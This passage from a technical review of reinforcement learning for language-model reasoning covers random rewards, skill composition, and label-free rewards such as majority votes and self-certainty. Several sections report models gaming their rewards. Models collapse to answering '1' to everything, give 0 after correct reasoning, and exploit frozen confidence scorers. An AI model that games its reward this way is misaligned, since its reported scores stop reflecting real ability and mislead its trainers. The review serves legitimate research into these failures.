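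$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The theorem adds that if nothing else in training depends on the checker, replacing it with any other checker leaves the probabilities of all possible training runs unchanged.

The proof compares two runs that use the same random numbers but different answer keys. Both start from the same model, so they produce the same first rollouts. The coin tosses are also the same, so the rewards and the first update are too. The two models are therefore identical after the first step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step.

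A model can't learn anything from a reward decided by a coin toss. This is a stronger claim than $J = 0$, because a model could in principle still learn something from a reward for sound reasoning even if that reward were equally common for right and wrong final answers, which would make $J = 0$.

The theorem does not imply that accuracy stays the same. For a small step size $\eta$ and a smooth measure of behaviour $f$, the expected change from one random update is approximately

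$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\nabla^2 f\,\Sigma\right)$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the random updates scatter and $\nabla^2 f$ how $f$ curves around the current parameters. If $f$ curves upwards in the directions where the updates scatter most, random movement raises it on average. This is the general form of the second-order effect suggested earlier for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It depends on the model and on the prompts, because both determine $\Sigma$, but the formula does not say whether accuracy will rise or fall.

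The theorem doesn't cover what the researchers do outside training either, such as picking the best run by its test score. They also chose the learning rate from an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs that they had scored against the correct answers.

### Identical rollouts, and prompts without a problem

According to Chen and colleagues' misalignment account, random rewards help a stronger model because it writes better rollouts. Mao and colleagues tested whether rollout quality fully explains the benefit by training two checkpoints, the last from pretraining and the first from mid-training, on the same rollouts. Each checkpoint wrote a set of rollouts, and both then trained on each set with the same coin-toss rewards. The researchers ran each combination 16 times, without clipping.

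| Rollouts written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the pretraining checkpoint from either set of rollouts, so the quality of the rollouts can't explain the difference. The statistical support is weak, because only one of the six tests planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple testing. That test showed that the mid-training checkpoint's accuracy changed more, in either direction, when both checkpoints trained on the pretraining checkpoint's rollouts. None of the tests established that the mid-training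 checkpoint improved more.

The scoring problem also affects these results. When only the text before an invented question was scored, the pretraining checkpoint fell from 41.5 percent to 28.8 percent on one set of rollouts and 21.2 percent on the other. The mid-training checkpoint rose from 14.5 percent to between 38 and 40 percent on both. The starting model clearly affected the outcome, but it is doubtful that the pretraining checkpoint was unresponsive to random rewards. It may have got worse in a way the main scorer missed.

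In another control, the researchers took the last mid-training checkpoint, which starts at 20.5 percent, and replaced the question in each training prompt with random tokens. One version kept the instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, while the other replaced that with random tokens too. Each version had 32 runs with coin-toss rewards.

With the instruction, four runs gained more than 10 points and the best reached 68.5 percent, but eight runs fell to 5 percent or lower and the average dropped to 17.5 percent. Without the instruction, every run ended between 14.5 and 23.0 percent. So the instruction made large changes possible, but it did not make random rewards helpful on average. The difference in large changes (16 runs with the instruction, none without) is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in improvements (four against none) could be.

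A likely reason is that the test prompts contain the same instruction, so changes to what the model writes after it carry over to the test. Training on gibberish mostly changes what the model writes in situations that don't occur in the test. However, the researchers also removed digits and words such as "answer" from the prompts that lacked the instruction, so the instruction may not be the only cause.

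Real arithmetic problems did no better than gibberish. Of 32 runs on the real problems, three improved by more than 10 points and 15 collapsed, and the average score was 14.0 percent. General-knowledge questions with the maths instruction averaged 23.3 percent over 16 runs, and one run reached 86.5 percent. On Qwen2.5-7B, gibberish with the instruction produced large gains in four of eight runs and raised the average score from about 44 to 51 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B, it produced one large gain and lowered the average.

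In a smaller experiment, random rewards also undid progress in two of five runs. All five used correct rewards for the first 50 steps and coin tosses for the remaining 450. The two runs had reached 78.5 and 90.5 percent by step 100, but finished at 1.0 and 3.0 percent. The other three ended between 54.0 and 90.5 percent.

### Planting and suppressing an answer before training

Comparing checkpoints doesn't show which of the many changes during pretraining made the difference. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly changed one thing, the probability that the model produces a particular output. That output was an exact line from a film, and a response earned the reward only if it contained the whole line. They used this reward to train ordinary models, models they had first taught the line, and models they had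 first trained never to produce it.

| Model | Untouched, before (%) | Untouched, after (%) | Planted, before (%) | Planted, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |

All four models with the line suppressed stayed at zero. The reward was perfectly informative ($J = 1$) in every run, but its effect ranged from no improvement to nearly the maximum possible, depending on how often the model produced the line on its own. A failure to improve is therefore no evidence that a reward lacks information, because the model may never have produced an output that was rewarded.

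A reward for partial success can help. When Clay and colleagues rewarded responses for being close to the line, measured in single-character edits, Qwen3-1.7B reached almost 50 percent. They then trained and tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME 2025 problem, which it initially solved 3.9 percent of the time. Rewarding only the final answer raised this to 10.2 percent, while rewarding each of five steps in a known solution raised it to 92.2 percent.

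They conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour that is practically absent from the base model, contrary to Yue and colleagues' view that RLVR only sharpens what the base model can already do. The problem they used is a poor test of that claim, because a model that succeeds 3.9 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so the behaviour was already there. When the researchers suppressed the answer so that the model did start at zero, step-by-step credit raised the average reward to about 0.6, but the model still never reached the answer. The experiment does show that more information in the reward can make a very large difference. A judge given the five steps of a solution provides much more information than a check on the final number.

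Clay and colleagues also gave random rewards on narrow and broad sets of prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when trained on 100 mathematics problems, but when trained on 10,000 ordinary chat prompts, it improved very little on MATH and got worse on AMC. When an instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model was trained on 100 mathematics prompts, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86 to about 32 percent, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions declined only slightly. When it was trained on 10,000 mixed prompts, all three collapsed around step 400.

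They attribute the difference to the breadth of the prompts, but the narrow sets were also 100 times smaller, so repetition could explain it instead. The gains from general-knowledge questions in *Probe with Participation Trophies* suggest that the subject of the prompts is not decisive. It may matter more whether the prompts contain the same instruction as the test.

The OLMo 3 results also seem to conflict with that paper's average gain of 17.7 points on the same family, but the starting points were very different. A random change can substantially improve a base model that scores 30 percent partly because it keeps writing after its answer. The same kind of change is more likely to lower the score of a tuned model that is already at 86 percent.

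### New skills from combining old ones

None of this shows whether RLVR can teach a model something it could not do at all. The best candidates for such a new ability are tasks that combine several known skills in a new way. Suppose that $g$ removes the first letter of a word and $f$ reverses a word. A model may know both operations and still fail to work out $f(g(\text{cat}))$, which is "ta".

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first made sure that the model had learned the individual functions, then used reinforcement learning to train it on compositions of them. The model could then solve compositions that were not in its training and that the base model could not solve. Yuan and colleagues report that the ability to combine skills also carried over to a different task without any reinforcement learning on combined problems from that task, as long as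 the model already had the task's basic skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced neither result.

That last comparison is important because both methods had the same material. But it does not isolate the reward, because only reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, including wrong ones. A run with random rewards would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on those attempts.

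In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the starting knowledge more tightly. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems that need 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths. In testing, an answer counted only if every intermediate step was also right, which excluded lucky guesses.

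On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever the training problems were, which matches the pattern Yue and colleagues found. The base model could occasionally solve problems of 11 to 14 operations but almost never those of 15 to 20. Training on the 11-to-14 range raised pass@128 on both ranges, by up to 42 points. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not produce such gains.

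The models therefore became able to solve problems longer than any they had trained on. Whether this counts as a new skill depends on whether we look at single steps or whole problems. Suppose a model gets each step right 70 percent of the time, independently. It solves a 10-step problem in 2.8 percent of attempts, so its pass@128 is 97 percent. It solves a 20-step problem in only 0.08 percent of attempts, for a pass@128 of about 10 percent. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90 percent, pass@128 on the 20-step problem becomes practically 100 percent. Training has only made the steps more reliable, but the model can now solve whole problems that it would rarely have solved in 128 attempts before.

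The sharpening formula can't settle the dispute about new skills because it treats each problem separately. It therefore can't predict how training on one problem affects the model's answers to another that uses the same steps.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested how much a model must know before reinforcement learning. They pretrained models on long problems in one setting, such as a zoo, and only on the simplest two-operation problems in another, such as a school. When the second setting made up 0.1 percent of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning did not extend the longer reasoning to that setting. When it made up 1 percent, reinforcement learning did so even for problems of 20 operations.

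Other experiments also point to a need for some prior abilities, but differ on which ones. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 percent on each, but almost always failed when a problem required two together. This is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' result, because the *OMEGA* training excluded combined problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practising single skills may not be enough for combining them, whereas training on combined tasks also improves the single skills.

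*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that it describes as in tension with Yuan and colleagues'. Its models could already perform the individual operations, and were trained by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. They improved only if their earlier training included worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, the longer chains may have been too hard at first for any rollout to earn a reward, as with the suppressed film line. Starting reinforcement learning with chains of two would test this.

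Models can also learn unevenly. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and could find solutions with a structure they hadn't seen. They learned solutions that divide into two balanced halves before they learned long one-sided chains, and they remained unreliable on some kinds of chain.

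### From small models to large training runs

Most of these models have between 100 million and 8 billion parameters, and the runs are short. A run in *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses 2,000 rollouts in total, about as many as Shao and colleagues used in two steps of a run. AI laboratories' runs are far larger than either.

At least some evidence from larger models supports the results on combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of ordinary problems, joined so that the answer to one feeds into the other, then tested them on chains of three. Training on the pairs instead of the original problems raised accuracy from 40.3 to 69.4 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58.5 to 78.4 percent for one with 30 billion. The gain at 14 billion was smaller, from 70.1 to 80.4 percent, but that model had less room to improve.

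There is much less evidence on random rewards for large models. The largest model in the experiments covered here is QwQ-32B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Clay and colleagues report that the OLMo 3 team found that random rewards did not improve OLMo 3's test scores.

DeepSeek-R1 reports a much larger run, in which reinforcement learning without worked examples beforehand raised a 671-billion-parameter base model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek also trained by large-scale reinforcement learning reached only 47.0 percent. DeepSeek has not released its pretraining data, and the paper contains no run with random rewards, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 55-point gain an uninformative reward would have produced. OpenAI has disclosed even less about the size, training data and reward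 design of o1 and o3.

The missing information about mid-training is a particular problem because, in OLMo2-7B, large gains from random rewards appeared only after the model had begun training on selected, task-like material. If a company's base model has had a lot of such training, random rewards might affect its performance more than they would affect a model trained mainly on web text.

Two of the findings make it unlikely that random drift explains the gains in large runs. Random-reward gains often vanished within a few hundred steps, and on a broad mix of prompts from OLMo 3's training set, random rewards destroyed abilities in all areas. If a company trains for thousands of steps on many kinds of task and sees steady improvement, the improvement probably comes from informative rewards. A short random-reward run from the same base model, with several seeds, would test this directly and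 take little compute compared with the main run.

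## Training runs that take their target from the model itself

A reward can be informative without an answer key. A model that solves a problem 60 percent of the time gives the right answer more often than any other, so a trainer can use the model's most common answer as the label. Other methods reward the model for being confident. All of these rewards are model-dependent targets, and early in training they can raise accuracy about as much as rewards based on correct answers do. In longer runs, accuracy usually falls while the reward keeps rising.

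### Rewards that need no answer key

Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning in *TTRL* (2025). The model samples $N$ answers to a problem $x$, and each rollout $y$ earns

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\Big[\text{ans}(y) = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{ans}(y_i)=a]\Big]$$

where $\text{ans}(y)$ is the rollout's final answer. The reward is 1 if that answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied the same reward to ordinary training problems.

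Intuitor, a method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, rewards confidence. Its reward, called *self-certainty*, is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from that. If there were only two possible tokens, a 50–50 choice would score 0, a 90–10 choice 0.51 and a 99–1 choice 1.61.

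Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, rewarded low entropy directly. They used a token-level and a trajectory-level version, which later comparisons write as

$$r_{\text{token}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's choice at one position. The token-level version gives the three example choices −0.69, −0.33 and −0.06. The trajectory-level version is the log-probability of the whole rollout divided by its length.

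None of these formulas uses the correct answer. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that self-certainty and both entropy rewards reduce policy entropy in a simplified model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that these rewards and the majority vote all raise the probability of answers the model already tends to give.

### Early gains

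The table shows accuracy before and after majority-vote training on each test's own questions. The figures come from Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 |
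| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.4 → 7.9 | 24.5 → 40.7 | 53.2 → 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 78.5 percent on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' experiment, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 73.6 percent in Wang and colleagues'. The models trained on the vote did about as well or better, but they had the advantage of training on the test questions. Their starting scores are also low again. Measured from Hochlehnert and colleagues' baseline of 64.3 percent, the 7B model's gain on MATH-500 from training on the vote shrinks from 37 points to 19.

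Shafayat and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with either reward and measuring its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. When the model trained on the MATH training problems or on older AIME problems, its accuracy peaked at about the same level with the vote as with correct rewards. When it trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition-style problems that shares its name with the algorithm, the model with the vote reached 75 percent of the final performance with correct rewards. Whichever set it trained on, the model's peak accuracy with the vote was roughly double its starting accuracy.

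Zhang and colleagues tested self-certainty and the two entropy rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, with MATH as the training data. They report that early accuracy matched or exceeded what correct rewards achieve, but their breakdown for Qwen2.5-3B suggests that much of the early gain came from the model learning to format answers it was already getting right. In the first 20 steps, the number of MATH-500 answers that were both correct and in the right format rose from 260 to 288, while the number of correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289.

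By step 40, both counts were down to 261. (The paper gives 235 for the second count, but that is the number of wrong answers, so two columns seem to have changed places in that row.)

### What happens in longer runs

| Run | Reward | Accuracy | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, three Qwen models on MATH | Self-certainty or entropy | Generally peaks before step 20, then declines, in some cases to below the starting level | Rises as the model becomes more certain |
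| Shafayat and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO | Majority vote | Peaks around steps 400–600, then collapses | Jumps as accuracy collapses |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, 32 rollouts per problem | Majority vote | Collapses within 180 steps | Keeps rising |
| The same with 16 rollouts | Majority vote | Collapses within 220 steps | Keeps rising |
| The same with the most stable settings | Majority vote | Collapses around step 1,000 | Keeps rising |

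The amount of training per step differs between rows. The peak comes after about 20,000 rollouts in the first row and after 200,000 to 300,000 in the second.

With correct rewards, Shafayat and colleagues' model kept improving slowly on DAPO after the majority-vote run peaked. After 1,200 steps, the majority-vote model was answering every problem with a string of incoherent tokens followed by the final answer 1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which the model could still do the reasoning but its final answer no longer depended on it. At step 846 of majority-vote training on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. All the rollouts agreed on 0, so the reward was 1.0.

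He and colleagues found that other rewards failed differently on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Both entropy rewards led to repetitive text, because a model can predict repeated text very confidently. A reward equal to the rollout's total probability led to very short answers. Performance declined most slowly with majority vote and self-certainty.

He and colleagues conclude that the rise and fall is universal and that tuning can only change when the collapse comes. Their own self-certainty runs are a partial exception, because accuracy stayed stable for every number of rollouts they tried, though it barely improved. Zhang and colleagues report another exception, in which Qwen2.5-Math kept improving throughout training. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model from the same family with a different reward, and it eventually collapsed, so Zhang and colleagues' model might also have collapsed in a longer run.

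Larger models weren't more stable. In runs by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. Shafayat and colleagues also saw Qwen3-14B-Base collapse on DAPO.

A model's earlier training made more difference. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, whereas a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning did not collapse in the same experiment. Across seven models, those that went longest without collapsing under majority vote also tended to gain most on AIME 2024 from correct rewards. He and colleagues therefore suggest using the step at which a model collapses as a low-compute test of which base model to train. Seven models are too few to show how reliable this test would be.

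### How a vote reinforces itself

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to a problem 60 percent of the time and the right answer 40 percent of the time. In a typical group of ten rollouts, six give the wrong answer and four give the right one, so the majority vote makes the wrong answer the target. Under GRPO, each wrong rollout gets an advantage of +0.82 and each correct one −1.22. The reward informativeness $J$ for this group is −1.

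The update makes the wrong answer more common, so that answer is more likely to win the next vote. He et al. describe this with the sharpening formula from earlier, with the winning answer in place of the correct one. A single update moves the model only part of the way to the formula's optimum. The table assumes that nine rollouts vote, that the wrong answer wins each time, and that each update multiplies its odds by 1.5.

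| Updates so far | Share of wrong answers, which is also the average reward (%) | Accuracy (%) | Chance that the wrong answer wins the next vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 73 |
| 1 | 69 | 31 | 89 |
| 2 | 77 | 23 | 97 |
| 3 | 84 | 16 | 99 |

With nine voting samples, the right answer has a 27 percent chance of winning the first vote, and the update would then make the two answers equally likely. With 64 samples, the wrong answer would win the first vote about 93 percent of the time. A larger vote is therefore more likely to reinforce the answer the model initially prefers, which may be why He and colleagues' runs collapsed sooner with more rollouts.

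*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if the vote always goes to the model's most probable answer, the probability of that answer approaches 1, whether or not it's correct.

The same process helps when the most common answer is right. Suppose a model chooses between two answers on each of 100 problems, giving one 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. If the more common answer is right on 70 problems and the other is right on the remaining 30, average accuracy starts at $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$, or 54 percent. If training makes the model always give its more common answer, accuracy rises to 70 percent without any information from outside the model.

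Over the whole set, $J$ starts at about 0.39, because 78 percent of the correct rollouts and 39 percent of the wrong ones earn the reward. Once the model always gives its preferred answer, every rollout earns the reward and $J$ is 0. A measured reward of 1.0 therefore means that the vote no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

But in this example accuracy rises to 70 percent and stays there. Strengthening the model's preferences on each problem separately can explain why the gains stop, but not why accuracy later collapses. The convergence theorem of He and colleagues doesn't explain the collapse either, because it assumes that the first winning answer on each problem keeps winning, and a model that answers 1 to everything has abandoned most of its original preferences.

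A collapse like that can happen only if training on some problems changes the model's answers to others. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward depends only on agreement, so a model can earn the maximum by giving the same answer to every problem. On hard problems, this may be easier to learn than the mathematics. It is also hard to undo, because the reward produces no update once all rollouts agree.

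Such transfer between problems can also help. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with the trajectory-level entropy reward. The model's most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems, and on the rest, training made its original answer more likely. In a second experiment, they trained on six problems where the highest-reward rollout was usually wrong, and the model still learned to solve two other problems. However, those two had also gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they may be unusually easy to correct.

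### Answers of medium frequency

Yu and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem and compared how often an answer appeared with whether it was right. Frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, but the reliability of those in between varied widely. On 933 AIME problems, this medium-frequency range ran from about 6 to 44 appearances, which would include a 60 percent share, or about 38 votes. Yu and colleagues conclude that medium-frequency answers account for most of the misleading reward.

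They also argue that GRPO makes the problem worse. If the winning answer has only 8 of 64 votes, each winning rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.58 if it has 48 votes. This rule suits a correct checker, since a rare success is worth reinforcing strongly, but in a vote, few winners mean the label is doubtful.

The effect is smaller for the problem as a whole. The advantages of all winning rollouts add up to 21 for the 8-vote winner and 28 for the 48-vote winner. Without the division by $\sigma$, the sums would be 7 and 12. The division therefore raises the doubtful label's weight from 58 to 76 percent of the reliable one's, a moderate change. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing the division improved accuracy from 15.8 to 20.6 percent on AIME 2024, a difference of about one and a half questions, and from 73.0 to 75.0 percent on MATH-500.

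Yu and colleagues then trained on only 32 of the 64 rollouts. They kept up to 16 rollouts with the winning answer and filled the remaining places with rollouts that gave the rarest answers. This selection alone changed average accuracy over the three tests from 45.9 to 46.1 percent on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 40.3 to 40.0 percent on Qwen2.5-3B and from 35.3 to 38.7 percent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

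If medium-frequency answers cause most of the harm, removing them should have helped more. The benefit may have been limited partly because the selection keeps the worst cases. A wrong answer that wins with 20 votes still supplies 16 rewarded rollouts, and the selection removes only the medium-frequency answers that lost the vote. The largest improvement on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B came from a later stage, which fine-tuned the model on its own winning answers and raised the average from 47.0 to 52.9 percent. These runs lasted a preset number of passes, so they don't show whether the method delays collapse.

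### What delays the collapse

Ordinary tuning can delay the collapse. In He and colleagues' runs, a drift penalty delayed it by about 40 steps. Splitting each batch into single-problem updates caused it within 20 steps, perhaps because the votes went out of date as the model changed. Even with every stabilising choice combined, the model lasted only about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

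Early stopping avoids the collapse without removing its cause. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to find the step where accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled set is enough to choose when to stop. But the method still needs some correct answers, and it gives up any improvement a longer run with correct rewards would have brought.

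Training on easier problems delays the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the base model's true success rate or, without labels, by how strongly its answers agreed. Neither subset produced a collapse in three passes, or about 1,090 steps, by which point accuracy was already falling in the run on the full set. Accuracy with either subset was comparable to that of training with correct rewards on the full set. They say that collapse could still happen with more training.

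Very small training sets were stable too. When He and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base 600 steps of majority-vote training, it remained stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems, but on every set of 512 or more the reward rose while correctness fell. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set the model soon gives consistent answers to every problem, after which further training changes it little. This would explain why training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 didn't cause a collapse. But their easy subsets contained about 5,800 problems, so size can't be the only factor.

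In one of He and colleagues' small sets, the majority answer was wrong on almost all 32 problems. After step 100, none of the votes matched the correct answer, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. Shao and colleagues saw similar gains from incorrect labels on an older model. An early gain from majority voting therefore doesn't prove that the votes were informative, though they were in the 100-problem example.

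Some methods try to improve the vote. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses votes on both the original question and a rephrased version. Voting accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models with this method but fell sharply on all three with ordinary majority voting. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with outside tools, which can overturn a popular wrong answer.

He and colleagues had models check their own answers to Countdown puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. The checks became less accurate around step 200 as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. So a reward based on the model's own judgment doesn't always lead to collapse, at least on a task that is easy to check. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026)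 describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is no formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable.

Freezing the labels removes the feedback, because giving an answer more often no longer makes it more likely to become the label. Like Shao and colleagues, Shafayat and colleagues used the untrained model's majority votes as labels for the whole run. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained much more stably than with recomputed votes and reached about the same accuracy. Wrong labels are never corrected. However, answering 1 to every problem gets almost no reward, because the stored labels differ from problem to problem. These are reasons to expect frozen labels to prevent this kind of collapse instead of postponing it, although the experiment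 covers only one model and a limited number of steps.

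## Does a fixed target deserve the credit for stable training?

Majority-vote training became much more stable when Shafayat and colleagues used stored votes instead of recomputing them. This supports the common view that RLVR is stable because its target is fixed. Random rewards seem to count against that view, because they provide no target answer, yet accuracy can still rise under them and hold for hundreds of steps.

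### Why a fixed target should help

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in six of ten rollouts and the same wrong answer in the other four. An update on another problem then reduces the correct rollouts to four. With an answer key, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82, so the next update pushes the model back towards the right answer. With a live vote, the wrong answer now has the majority and becomes the target, so the next update makes the error worse.

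The argument for a fixed target generalises from this example. If the target doesn't depend on the model's current outputs, the model's errors can't shift it. The model may still get worse for a while, but training will keep rewarding recovery.

A fixed target can help a model recover only while the model still sometimes gives the stored answer. If all ten rollouts are wrong, there is no update, so even a perfect answer key can't correct a model that answers 1 to everything. The stored answer also has to be right, because a wrong one would pull the model towards the error just as steadily.

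### Information and independence

The objection based on random rewards treats two properties as one. A target is *informative* if its rewards distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as measured by $J$. It is *independent* if the rule for giving rewards does not change as the model changes. A fixed target is independent by definition, but not necessarily informative.

| Target | Information about correctness | Independent of the current model? | Accuracy during training |
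|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Full | Yes | Kept improving on DAPO after live votes had peaked |
| Frozen majority labels | Partial | Yes | About as high as with live votes, and much more stable |
| Frozen wrong labels | Misleading | Yes | Rose by 24 points in 300 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Random reward | None | Yes | Rose and held for 300 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but often rose and fell back on OLMo2-7B |
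| Live votes or confidence | Partial at first | No | Usually rose and then fell or collapsed |

A random reward carries no information about whether an answer is correct, but it is still independent of the model being trained, so it doesn't test whether that independence keeps training stable. Testing that requires a reward that depends on the model.

Random rewards do test the stronger claim that independence is enough on its own to keep training stable, and the results count against it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, more than half of the random-reward runs that reached 50 percent accuracy in mid-training had fallen back below it by step 500. This is unsurprising, since random rewards don't steer the model back towards the right answer when accuracy drops.

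A fixed target that is mostly wrong seems to lower final accuracy without necessarily causing a collapse. Zhu and Kang replaced correct labels with the model's own wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when they replaced 10 percent of the labels, and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. However, 16.4 percent of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be correct.

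### Frozen and live targets on the same model

The comparison by Shafayat and colleagues comes close to a proper test of whether a fixed target stabilizes training. Both runs started with majority votes from the same untrained model, so the labels were equally informative at first, apart from sampling noise. After that, one run updated its labels as the model changed, while the other kept its original labels.

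The usual stabilisers can't easily explain the difference. Training on live votes collapsed even with the default settings of 16 problems per step, 32 fresh rollouts per problem, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a drift penalty with a weight of 0.001. The algorithm was RLOO, described as making a single update per batch, so clipping would have had no effect.

This is the best evidence that independence contributes something to stability, but it is one comparison on one model. Freezing the labels also changes which problems produce updates. A live vote always picks an answer from the current rollouts, but a stored answer may not appear among them. An answer the model gives 5 percent of the time is absent from a group of 32 rollouts about 19 percent of the time, and the group then produces no update. The frozen run may therefore have trained somewhat less on hard problems, and training on easier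 problems also delays collapse.

Freezing a target doesn't always help. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments on Intuitor, which uses a confidence score called self-certainty as the reward. The model began to exploit a frozen copy of the scorer near step 100, while training with the live scorer stayed stable for 150 steps. The same review notes that live self-certainty collapsed in longer runs elsewhere, so 150 steps is weak evidence that the live version is safe.

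The difference probably comes from what the trainer freezes. A stored label matches only one answer to one problem, but a frozen confidence scorer rates any text, so the model can find text that rates highly without solving the problem. Mittal and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded high probability under a frozen base model and got very short answers.

A target doesn't have to be wholly independent of the model, either. In *Checking the Checkers*, the model's majority vote proposes an answer and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, decides whether to accept it. On three models this did about as well as correct labels, with one pair of averages at 35.40 and 35.56 percent. In another experiment, using correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. A modest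 amount of outside information can apparently keep training stable with a partly model-dependent target, provided it covers the problems where the majority vote is wrong.

### Random errors in a fixed checker

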